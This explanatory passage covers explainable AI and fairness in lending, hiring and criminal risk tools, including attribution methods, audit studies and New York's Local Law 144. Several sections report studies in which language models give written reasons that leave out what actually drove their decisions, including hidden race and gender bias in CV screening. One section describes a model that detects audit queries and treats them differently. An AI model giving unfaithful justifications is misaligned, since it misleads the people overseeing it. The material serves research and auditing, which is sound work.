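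Rudin thinks a dispute about COMPAS, a tool for predicting re-arrest, involved this kind of confusion. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race except through its links with age and criminal history. If so, an explanation that a person was rated high-risk because they were Black would match the scores without describing how COMPAS produced them. Rudin is right that such a model cannot prove that COMPAS uses race. But a statistical link between race and the scores is relevant to disparate impact even if race is not an input.

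### Why one explanation cannot reveal a group disparity

Even a perfect explanation of Ruth's score would not show whether the lender's formula disadvantages her ethnic group. Suppose the lender works in two cities, and 30% of applicants in each live in listed postcodes. In the first city, group B makes up 40% of applicants, and 60% of group B live in listed postcodes, compared with 10% of group A. The postcode deduction therefore lowers group B's average score by 6 points and group A's by 1. In the second city, 30% of each group live in listed postcodes, so the deduction lowers both groups' average scores by 3 points.

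Ruth's explanation is −6, −6 and −7 in both cities. The cities differ in where other people live, which her explanation does not include. She could reasonably suspect the postcode and know what to ask about, but she could not show that it harms one group more than another.

An auditor who had every applicant's attributions and recorded ethnicity could find that the postcode accounts for 5 points of the gap in the first city and none in the second.

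### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations are sometimes wrong, but also has practical reasons for wanting lenders to use a formula like Ruth's from the start. When something goes wrong with a black box, the lender has to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation. It is also hard to combine a black box's output with facts that the model leaves out. COMPAS, for example, does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this, but they could see the omission if they were given a scorecard.

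Interpretability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. The researchers made larger gains by seeing what a model was doing, finding errors in the data and false assumptions, and rebuilding the model.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate simple models usually exist. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. Such a model is not guaranteed to exist, and a lender would still have to find it. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that required entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin,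 whose team won a prize for its additive model, reports that black boxes performed no better than interpretable models on FICO's data.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack analysts who can build them. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions the harm from a flawed model outweighs this expense. However, the company pays for the analysts, while the harm falls on other people, such as a prisoner who may serve a longer sentence because of a mistyped entry in a complicated score. A company may also struggle to sell a model that anyone can copy from a page.

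Rudin therefore suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems easier to apply, because a regulator would not have to decide in advance how small a difference counts as equal performance. This rule would also force organisations to try building an interpretable model.

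### How much accuracy do interpretable models lose?

Researchers often measure accuracy by the AUC. For loans, this is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on several sets of credit data, in which ensembles, models that combine many smaller ones, gained 3 to 5 AUC points (0.03 to 0.05). This advantage is evidence against any general claim that the choice of method makes no difference. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box scored 0.917 and an additive model with smooth curves scored 0.900, so the black box ranked 17 more pairs correctly out of every thousand. The two comparisons used different data, so they cannot show how much of the gap found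 in 2015 an additive model would close.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, used newer additive models to test the assumption that interpretability reduces accuracy. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call the 2025 results strong evidence against that assumption. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods with one another, but not with black boxes, on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting a number. No method was reliably ahead at sorting cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will and won't default, so a lender would have to try several. Methods that search for the shortest possible model took much longer to train.

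*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. They remain competitive on tabular data, and for lending the evidence points to a small loss of accuracy, and sometimes none. Even a small loss can cost a large bank a lot of money, and it can also hurt applicants, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid.

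*Evaluating Explanation Methods* also replies directly to Rudin. It measures how well a black box's explanations alone predict outcomes, and finds that they lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown. If so, the lender could keep the more accurate model and explain it afterwards. In theory, only dependence between inputs causes any loss, and at the levels typical of such data the loss is 1% to 2% of the variation explained.

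This is a good reply for a lender that wants to know how its model behaves overall. It is less reassuring about bias, because proxies arise from dependence between inputs, and Ruth cannot tell from a small average loss whether her own explanation is accurate. The researchers also report that, while developing their tests, they read the wrong field of LIME's output, which reversed every explanation. A lender that made the same mistake might tell Ruth that her low income had helped her. The researchers caught the error and added an automatic check for it.

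### The survey of claims about fairness

Deck and colleagues examined what researchers say explanations can do for fairness. They began with 1,003 records found by September 2022, narrowed them to 122 articles, and followed citations until they had 175. They found seven claims and raised objections to each:

1. Explanations help to achieve fairness in general. People can understand a model completely and still think it unfair, and a comparison of outcomes can show that it meets a fairness standard without any explanation.
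2. Explanations let people report whether a model is fair. Many articles treat low importance for a protected trait as proof, which proxies make unsafe.
3. Explanations reveal where unfairness comes from. The answer depends on the definition of fairness that the analyst starts with, and articles often leave it unstated.
4. Explanations help to reduce unfairness. Deleting the input that an explanation picks out may leave its proxies in place.
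5. Explanations help people to judge fairness. The organisation being judged often decides what they see.
6. Explanations make people regard a system as fairer. This is only desirable if the system is fair, and opinions depend heavily on whether people got the result they wanted.
7. Explanations let people adjust decisions to their own sense of fairness. There is little evidence that current methods give them the right information for this.

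Removing a trait can also make a model less fair, which is a further difficulty for the fourth claim. Deck and colleagues give the example of college entrance tests. Some students can afford coaching and several attempts, so the same mark may mean different things for different groups. A model that is given each student's group can adjust for this, whereas a model without that information will tend to follow the pattern of the majority.

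Deck and colleagues conclude that many of the claims are vague, give no moral reason why the kind of fairness involved matters, or overstate what the methods can do. They ask anyone making such a claim to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method leads to it, and who benefits, but they do not conclude that explanations are useless. "Attributions can help Ruth to see that her address counted against her" would pass this test, unlike "Explainable AI ensures fair lending."

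### Whether explanations themselves are fair

In a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard examine whether explanations are fair to different groups. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in a protected trait. Both get the loan, so comparing outcomes reveals no bias. But the model penalises one more heavily for debt and counts the other's income more favourably. They call this procedural bias.

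Their test is that the pattern of explanations should not depend on people's group when they are alike in every relevant respect, not counting protected traits and their proxies. Ruth's formula would fail this test in the first of the lender's two cities and pass it in the second. Among people with the same income and credit history, the formula gives −7 to those in listed postcodes and +3 to everyone else. If the figures for where people live hold at every income, 60% of group B in the first city get the −7, compared with only 10% of group A.

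Deciding what counts as a proxy is difficult, and the auditor still has to do it, though the test makes the decision explicit. Income also differs between the districts, so a strict auditor might exclude it and find more unfairness, while a lenient one might accept the postcode as relevant and find none.

Popoola and Sheppard also argue that explanations may be less accurate for minorities. LIME's simple formula, for instance, may fit badly where the lender has few records of people like the applicant, or where the model behaves in a complicated way. Even when explanations are equally accurate for everyone, they can be harder for some people to understand or act on. Popoola and Sheppard say that no existing metric measures this difference, and recommend testing explanations on people from the affected groups.

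Their boldest claim is that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness" if they use only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose an auditor sends the lender invented applications and explains the resulting scores. A dishonest lender could build a model that detects the invented applications and scores them without the postcode, while real applicants still lose their 10 points. The auditor's explanations would accurately describe the fair formula but miss the one used on real applicants.

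An outsider with this limited access therefore cannot rule out cheating. This is much less of a problem for a lender that honestly wants to examine its own model. An auditor who has the formula does not need to infer it from invented applications, but must check that the lender uses the same formula on real people.

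## When do explanations mislead the people who check them?

Explanations often mislead auditors even when nobody intends them to. An explanation of a lender's model may not match the model, or the auditor may misread one that does. A better explanation method could fix the mismatch but would not prevent the misreading. Organisations can also make explanations misleading on purpose, as Popoola and Sheppard document.

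### Methods that disagree

Ruth's second lender calculates her score as 20 + 0.6 × income in thousands + 2 × years of credit history − 10 for a listed postcode. One kind of attribution method measures how sensitive the score is to each input, which for this formula gives the weights. Another kind multiplies each weight by Ruth's figure for that input. SHAP compares her figures with the average applicant's.

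| Method | Income | Credit history | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | +0.6 | +2 | −10 |
| Sensitivity × Ruth's figure | +24 | +10 | −10 |
| SHAP | −6 | −6 | −7 |

Income is the biggest point in Ruth's favour in the second row and a reason for refusing her in the third. The arithmetic is right in both rows, because she got 24 points for income and the average applicant got 30.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when the methods picked different main inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They were not much bothered by differences in the numbers, which nearly all of them thought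 were not comparable. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers turned these complaints into measures. Sign agreement, for example, is the share of the main inputs that appear in both explanations with the same sign. The last two rows of Ruth's table match only on the postcode, so their sign agreement is 1/3.

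Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on several datasets, including COMPAS records for 4,937 defendants. When the model was a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which had 20 inputs instead of seven. Disagreement was also at least as great for neural networks as for logistic regression.

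Some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. Plain sensitivity agreed closely with a smoothed version of itself, and sensitivity multiplied by the input agreed closely with the related method of integrated gradients. Pairs with one method from each group disagreed strongly, much as the first two rows of Ruth's table do. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either method is wrong, but an auditor has to know what each one measures.

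Many practitioners apparently lack a sound way to choose between conflicting explanations. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Krishna and colleagues chose the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so the study doesn't measure how often such conflicts arise at work.

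*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare auditors some confusion, but methods that agree can still all be wrong about the model.

### Different reasons from the same method

Even a single method can give the same applicant different reasons on different runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses someone a loan with high confidence. With the model and applicant unchanged, SHAP's three main reasons were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan on one run, and savings, the state of the checking account and credit history on another.

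The usual cause is sampling. Comparing Ruth with every other applicant can take a long time, so the software often compares her with a random sample of 100. Suppose the sample has an average income of 52,000 instead of 50,000 and includes 36 people from listed postcodes instead of 30. Neither difference would be unusual in a sample of that size. Income now accounts for 0.6 × (40 − 52) = −7.2 and the postcode for −10 + 3.6 = −6.4, so income replaces the postcode as her main reason.

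Hwang and colleagues repeated such runs on four datasets with several kinds of model, and retrained the models from different random starting points to see whether training or explaining caused more of the disagreement. Training generally mattered more on the two small datasets, of 392 and 988 people, and explaining mattered more on the two with about 45,000. The reasons changed even when the model was confident of its prediction. A common measure of the distance between explanations tended to hide this, because a shift of a point or so is small but can change which reason comes first.

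Larger samples help, but they take longer, and one set of explanations for 9,000 people already took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Replacing the sample with a few typical profiles made repeated runs agree better, but the results could differ sharply from an explanation based on everyone. Hwang and colleagues recommend treating a single run as one draw from a range of possible explanations. A lender could therefore run SHAP several times and send Ruth only the reasons that keep appearing. For a formula as simple as hers, it could avoid the problem by using all the applicants instead of a sample.

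### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Retrained models can give different reasons even when every explanation is accurate. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a systematic review, describes how models that fit the same data about equally well, known as a Rashomon set, may make different decisions about the same person or give different explanations.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared how the ten best models for each of 81 datasets ranked the inputs. It argues that equally accurate models can rank inputs substantially differently, so an explanation of one model is an unreliable guide to how the inputs relate to the outcome in the real world.

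If Ruth's lender used branches instead of postcodes, an accurate explanation would show a deduction for using certain branches. A loan officer who keeps seeing "branch: −7" could easily and wrongly conclude that customers of those branches are unreliable, although the figure describes only how the lender's model works.

### Explanations that fit some groups less well

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested whether explanations are less accurate for some groups than for others. They measured fidelity, which is how closely the simple model behind an explanation matches the black box. One measure of fidelity is the share of cases in which both give the same answer. They used four datasets, two kinds of black box and four explanation methods. These are their results for LIME, which fits a simple formula around each case, when the black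 box was a neural network:

| Prediction | Groups compared | Fidelity of worst-served group, in points below average | Mean difference between groups, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men and women | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Men and women | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Re-offending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The size of the problem depends on the data, and minorities did not always get the worst explanations. In the first row, the group with worse explanations is 20.6 points behind the other group but only 6.9 points behind the average, so it must be the larger group.

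When the black box was a logistic regression, which a simple formula can approximate more easily, LIME's largest gap was 2.4 points. SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, because the shares it assigns to the inputs always add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs. Lenders may well do the same to avoid sending an applicant like Ruth a list of 40 reasons.

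These errors matter to an auditor who uses a simple surrogate to judge whether the black box is fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate misstates the gap in approval rates between two groups by exactly the difference in their average errors, where a wrong approval counts as +1 and a wrong refusal as −1.

Suppose the black box approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, and the surrogate matches it in 90% of cases in each group. If the mismatches are all refusals in group A and all approvals in group B, the surrogate approves 50% of group A and 52% of group B. An 18-point gap in favour of group A then appears as a 2-point gap in favour of group B. An auditor who checked only that fidelity was equal would miss this, but could catch it by checking the direction of the errors or by comparing the black box's own decisions for the two groups.

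The researchers tried to repair the explanations. Retraining LIME's formulas with more weight on the cases they had got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets, though gaps of one or two points sometimes remained. Giving surrogate decision trees equal numbers of examples from each group mostly did not help. Making the black box fairer worked better in one case, where the gap in a tree's fidelity for law students fell from 7.4 points to 0.8.

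Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who relies on these explanations. They estimated that unequal fidelity could cause more than 200 wrong decisions in a year with 60,000 law school applicants. This estimate is weak evidence because its assumptions about how explanations sway people come from experiments on a different task.

### Which unfairness people notice

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether the type of explanation affects what people notice. They asked 160 American crowd workers to judge a model that predicted re-offending. Some saw a model trained on raw data, which gave African Americans a higher risk. Others saw a model trained on data that the researchers had altered to reduce this effect. Each participant got one type of explanation:

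- An influence explanation showed how strongly each input counted in the model.
- A demographic explanation gave the past re-offending rate for each category of defendant, such as an age group.
- A sensitivity explanation listed the changes that would have reversed the prediction, such as a different race.
- A case-based explanation described similar defendants in the data and what had happened to them.

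Participants rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale. Two of the six came from a small set of borderline cases in which changing only the defendant's race reversed the raw model's prediction.

On average, people rated the raw model as less fair than the altered one, and the two borderline cases as less fair than the other four. The difference between the cases was clearer when people saw sensitivity or case-based explanations, which concern a particular defendant. Sensitivity explanations seemed to expose the use of race best, but only to people who already objected to it. A third of participants thought that using race was fair or had no strong view, and they did not rate the raw model as less fair than the altered one.

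The evidence for this last pattern is not strong. The effect specific to sensitivity explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.66) until the researchers accounted for people's prior views (p = 0.03), and several other effects were marginal. The participants were also not judges, and they rated predictions without deciding what should happen to anyone.

The result is still plausible, and it matters for which explanation Ruth's lender should send. A sensitivity explanation is a kind of counterfactual, and a reader who sees nothing wrong with using postcodes will not see a sensitivity explanation about Ruth's address as a sign of unfairness.

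### Bias that works through a proxy

In that experiment the explanations could mention race by name. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the model uses a proxy instead. They showed 350 crowd workers real loan applications with an invented gender or university added. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which served as a proxy for gender. The model favoured men, predicting on-time repayment for three of every five men and two of every five women that a participant saw, an impact ratio of 0.67.

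Participants saw ten applications with the model's predictions and judged whether each applicant would repay on time. Some also saw a chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction. The table shows the effect of adding the chart.

| Effect of the chart | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, out of 5 | −0.89 | No significant change |
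| Share of women accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Women's acceptance rate ÷ men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

People noticed that the model was unfair when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed the university. In both cases they accepted fewer women than people who saw no chart did. The researchers suggest that the chart helped people rationalise the model's predictions. One participant wrote of a woman from a women's college that "the applicant didn't go to a good college". The chart correctly showed that the university had lowered the score, but the participant misread it.

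Before a second round of ten applications, the researchers told all participants that the model had failed a common test for equal acceptance rates. They also told some participants whose model used the university which colleges were mostly for women. These disclosures did not significantly change the impact ratio for participants without charts. For those with charts showing the university, the ratio rose by 0.10 after the first disclosure alone and by 0.16 after both. One participant who was not persuaded wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

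The disclosures mainly undid the harm from the chart. People with the chart and both disclosures did not have a significantly better ratio than people who had been given neither the chart nor the disclosures. Everyone also heard about the failed test before the second round, so it is hard to separate the effect of the disclosures from that of practice, or of the fairness questions that participants answered between rounds.

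The participants were not loan officers and saw applicants one at a time, which made it hard to judge who was a strong candidate. Even so, if staff at Ruth's lender review refusals with a chart that includes the postcode, the lender should probably also tell them who lives in the listed districts.

People who notice unfairness don't always correct it well, either. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, in which explanations that highlighted protected traits made people think a system was less fair. People who thought it less fair overruled it more often, even where this made the decisions less fair. Goyal and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment on rental housing by Wang, Liang and Yin, in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, even after they no longer had access to the model. A company therefore can't show that its human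 review works by counting how often staff overrule the model.

### Reasons that language models write for themselves

An employer that screens CVs with a language model can ask the model to explain each decision. The model generates that explanation too, and it may not describe what determined the decision. Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions and wrote justifications that did not mention the pattern.

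Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for the same problem in hiring. They used 111 real CVs from IT workers, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (man or woman). They asked several models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, and the main results are averages over the four.

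With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

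Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps reached 12 points across the experiments. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller.

All these gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that passages about diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but the gaps remained about as large when they deleted those passages. In a well-known experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan had found the opposite racial bias in human employers, who invited more applicants with White-sounding names to interview. An auditor who tested only for bias against Black candidates would have missed the bias in their favour.

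Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They looked especially closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason before answering. In one test, it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 CVs. None of its reasoning on those CVs acknowledged race or gender.

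In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", saying that her technical skills from government work were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, and gave as one reason that his experience was mostly in government and the military. Either explanation looks reasonable alone. A single pair proves little, because a language model may answer the same question differently if asked again, but a consistent gap of 10 points is much stronger evidence.

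This failure differs from the one in the loan experiment. Goyal's participants misread a faithful chart, so telling them about women's colleges helped. Todd Baker's reviewer could read the model's paragraph carefully and still not find the bias, because the paragraph leaves it out. Finding it requires comparing decisions on matched CVs.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, so removing names from CVs would not have eliminated the racial bias.

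They therefore tried to change how the model represents race and gender. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The researchers edited these in four steps:

1. They gave the model invented descriptions of people from two groups and averaged the activations for each group.
2. The difference between the averages gave a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to race or gender.
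3. They found the neutral point halfway between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model read a real CV, they moved its activations to the neutral point along that direction and left everything else alone.

The last step follows this formula:

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ is the CV's position along that direction, and b is the neutral point. If the two groups average 2 and 6, the neutral point is 4. A CV at 5.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2.5 moves up by 1.5, so both end at 4. The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every layer and for every piece of the text.

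The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, in all four open models the researchers tested. It also worked for the college affiliations. This is good evidence that the direction captures something general about race, because the researchers had found it using invented descriptions that signalled race in other ways.

The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. With realistic prompts, it raised one model's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67% and lowered another's from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this is hard to accept for the first model, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. If it had started with race and gender gaps of 12 points each, raising everyone to the level of Black women would have added only 12 points to the overall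 rate. The edit probably also made the model more lenient, and an employer would have to adjust for that.

An employer can make this edit only with access to the model's internals, which vendors of commercial models do not usually provide. The study covered only Black and White candidates, and men and women, and it did not use detailed job descriptions. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so the gaps may be a different size in the tools employers use now. An employer that uses the edit should check it by changing the names on its own CVs and comparing the decisions, because the models' written reasons did not reveal the bias.

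## What do bias audits find, and what follows from them?

An auditor can look for bias by comparing how often each group gets a favourable decision, which requires no explanation of how the model works. Suppose Ruth's lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 180 of 500 from group B. The approval rates are 60% and 36%, so the impact ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.60 = 0.60.

American guidance on hiring generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact". This four-fifths rule is not the legal test for discrimination. The federal agency that enforces employment law has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

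### Why a low ratio is not proof

If a group is small, a low ratio may be due to chance. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which collects the city's law on hiring software with its rules and guidance, includes an invented example. A program selects 215 of 412 white men and 7 of 17 Native American women, so the women's ratio is 0.79. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap of 24 percentage points at Ruth's lender, because random variation in groups as large as the lender's would typically produce a gap of about 3 points.

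The lender may also have a good reason for the gap. If applicants from group B have missed more payments, a formula that counts missed payments will refuse more of them. US law has traditionally dealt with this in three steps. First, someone shows that a practice harms one group disproportionately, and the ratio is evidence only for this step. Second, the lender can show that the practice meets a legitimate business need. Third, the practice is still unlawful if the lender could reasonably have met that need equally well in a less harmful way.

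A high ratio doesn't show that a lender is treating groups fairly, either. A lender that approved 98% of group A and 90% of group B would have a ratio of 0.92, but it would refuse people from group B five times as often as people from group A.

### What an auditor needs to see

An outsider with only the published ratio can do little more than check the arithmetic. With a record of every application and decision, an auditor could see whether the gap comes from one branch or one type of loan, and whether applicants with similar finances got similar results. With access to the model as well, the auditor could rerun the applications without the postcode and see how much of the gap disappears.

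Documents show what the lender knew and which options it rejected, which Ruth could never work out by sending in test applications. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes a memo that American lenders often prepare for regulators when they want to use a model that disadvantages a group. The memo lists the model's inputs, accuracy and test results, and records whether the lender found a fairer model and, if so, why the lender did not use it.

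How much auditors see often depends on what they negotiate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules specify what an audit must report but leave open how auditors get access to the algorithm, what other evidence they should collect and how they should interpret it.

### COMPAS and conflicting measures of fairness

Even with full access, an auditor has to decide what to measure. The best-known dispute over this choice was about COMPAS, the tool for predicting re-arrest. In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS ratings of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who were not re-arrested within two years, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the ratings meant much the same for both groups, because about six in ten of the defendants rated as higher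 risk in each group were re-arrested.

Both claims can be true at once. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, and people in group A are re-arrested more often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk and re-arrested | 300 | 120 |
| Rated high-risk but not re-arrested | 200 | 80 |
| Share of high-risk people who were re-arrested | 60% | 60% |
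| Share of re-arrested people whom the tool had rated high-risk | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people not re-arrested whom the tool had rated high-risk | 40% | 10% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable for both groups, and the tool finds the same share of those who go on to be re-arrested. But a person who would not have been re-arrested is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in group A. The last row follows from the others:

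$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-p}{p} \times t$$

Here b is the share of the group who are re-arrested (the base rate), p is the share of people rated high-risk who are re-arrested, and t is the share of re-arrested people whom the tool had rated high-risk. Since p and t are the same for both groups, only the first fraction differs, at 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. Unless the base rates are equal or the tool never raises a false alarm, at least one of the three measures must differ between the groups.

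Auditors therefore have to choose a measure of fairness, and the choice depends on which mistakes matter most. A judge wants a high-risk rating to mean the same likelihood of reoffending for every group, but a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about being wrongly rated high-risk. The base rates are also open to dispute because they are calculated from arrests, not crimes, so heavier policing of one group would raise its rate.

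Lenders also choose how to measure bias, which gives them some control over the result. A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues that the institution compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it does not make the historical differences worse. Ruth's lender could pass that test with an impact ratio of 0.60 if group B had defaulted more often in the past.

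### New York's Local Law 144

New York City has tried to make this kind of testing compulsory for hiring. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines go up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

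The auditor must calculate impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the broader categories. In another of the city's invented examples, a program scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women is 0.82, but the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, because only 3 of 12 score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. The law does not require any test for age or disability.

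For tools that give scores, the city counts how many people in each group score above the median, but the employer may use a different cutoff. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 in each group score above the median, so the ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 are from group A and 5 from group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

The law also does not require employers to take any specific action if an audit seems to show a disparate impact, according to New York City's guidance. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a rejected candidate could cite a published ratio as evidence in a claim under those laws.

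### How many employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent notices by email. The city's rules also cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Because employers judge for themselves whether they are covered, outsiders cannot tell whether an omission is lawful, which the researchers call "null compliance".

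Employers also have a reason not to publish. The researchers calculate a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year, and point out that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 gives potential claimants evidence they could not easily have obtained otherwise.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with *Null Compliance*, where nearly all the ratios were above 0.80, because each audit can include many ratios. A full audit has 23, of which 20 can fall below 1, since the top group in each comparison always has a ratio of 1. If each of those 20 had a 4% chance of being below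 0.80, independently of the others, 56% of audits would include at least one ratio below 0.80.

Missing data makes many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a program selects 50% of men and 90 of the 200 applicants known to be women, a ratio of 0.90. It also assesses 100 people whose sex is unknown. If all 100 were women and the program rejected them, women's selection rate would be 90 ÷ 300 = 30% and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 100 were women and it selected them, the rate would be 63% and the ratio 1.27.

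Using such extreme assumptions, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They concede that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. This second figure is more realistic, but it would still be too low if people from one group were less willing to state their race.

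Some audits used test data instead of real decisions. The city allows this when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports did it. At least one used invented applicants with randomly generated scores. An audit like that will tend to show equal treatment whatever the tool does. The city also lets employers pool their data, so an employer may publish a ratio based largely on other companies' applicants.

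### What the State Comptroller found

New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

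The department relied mainly on complaints, but few people would know that a program had assessed them, let alone whether it needed an audit. Even those who did complain might not have reached the right office. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools went astray. Staff on the line told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out these bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

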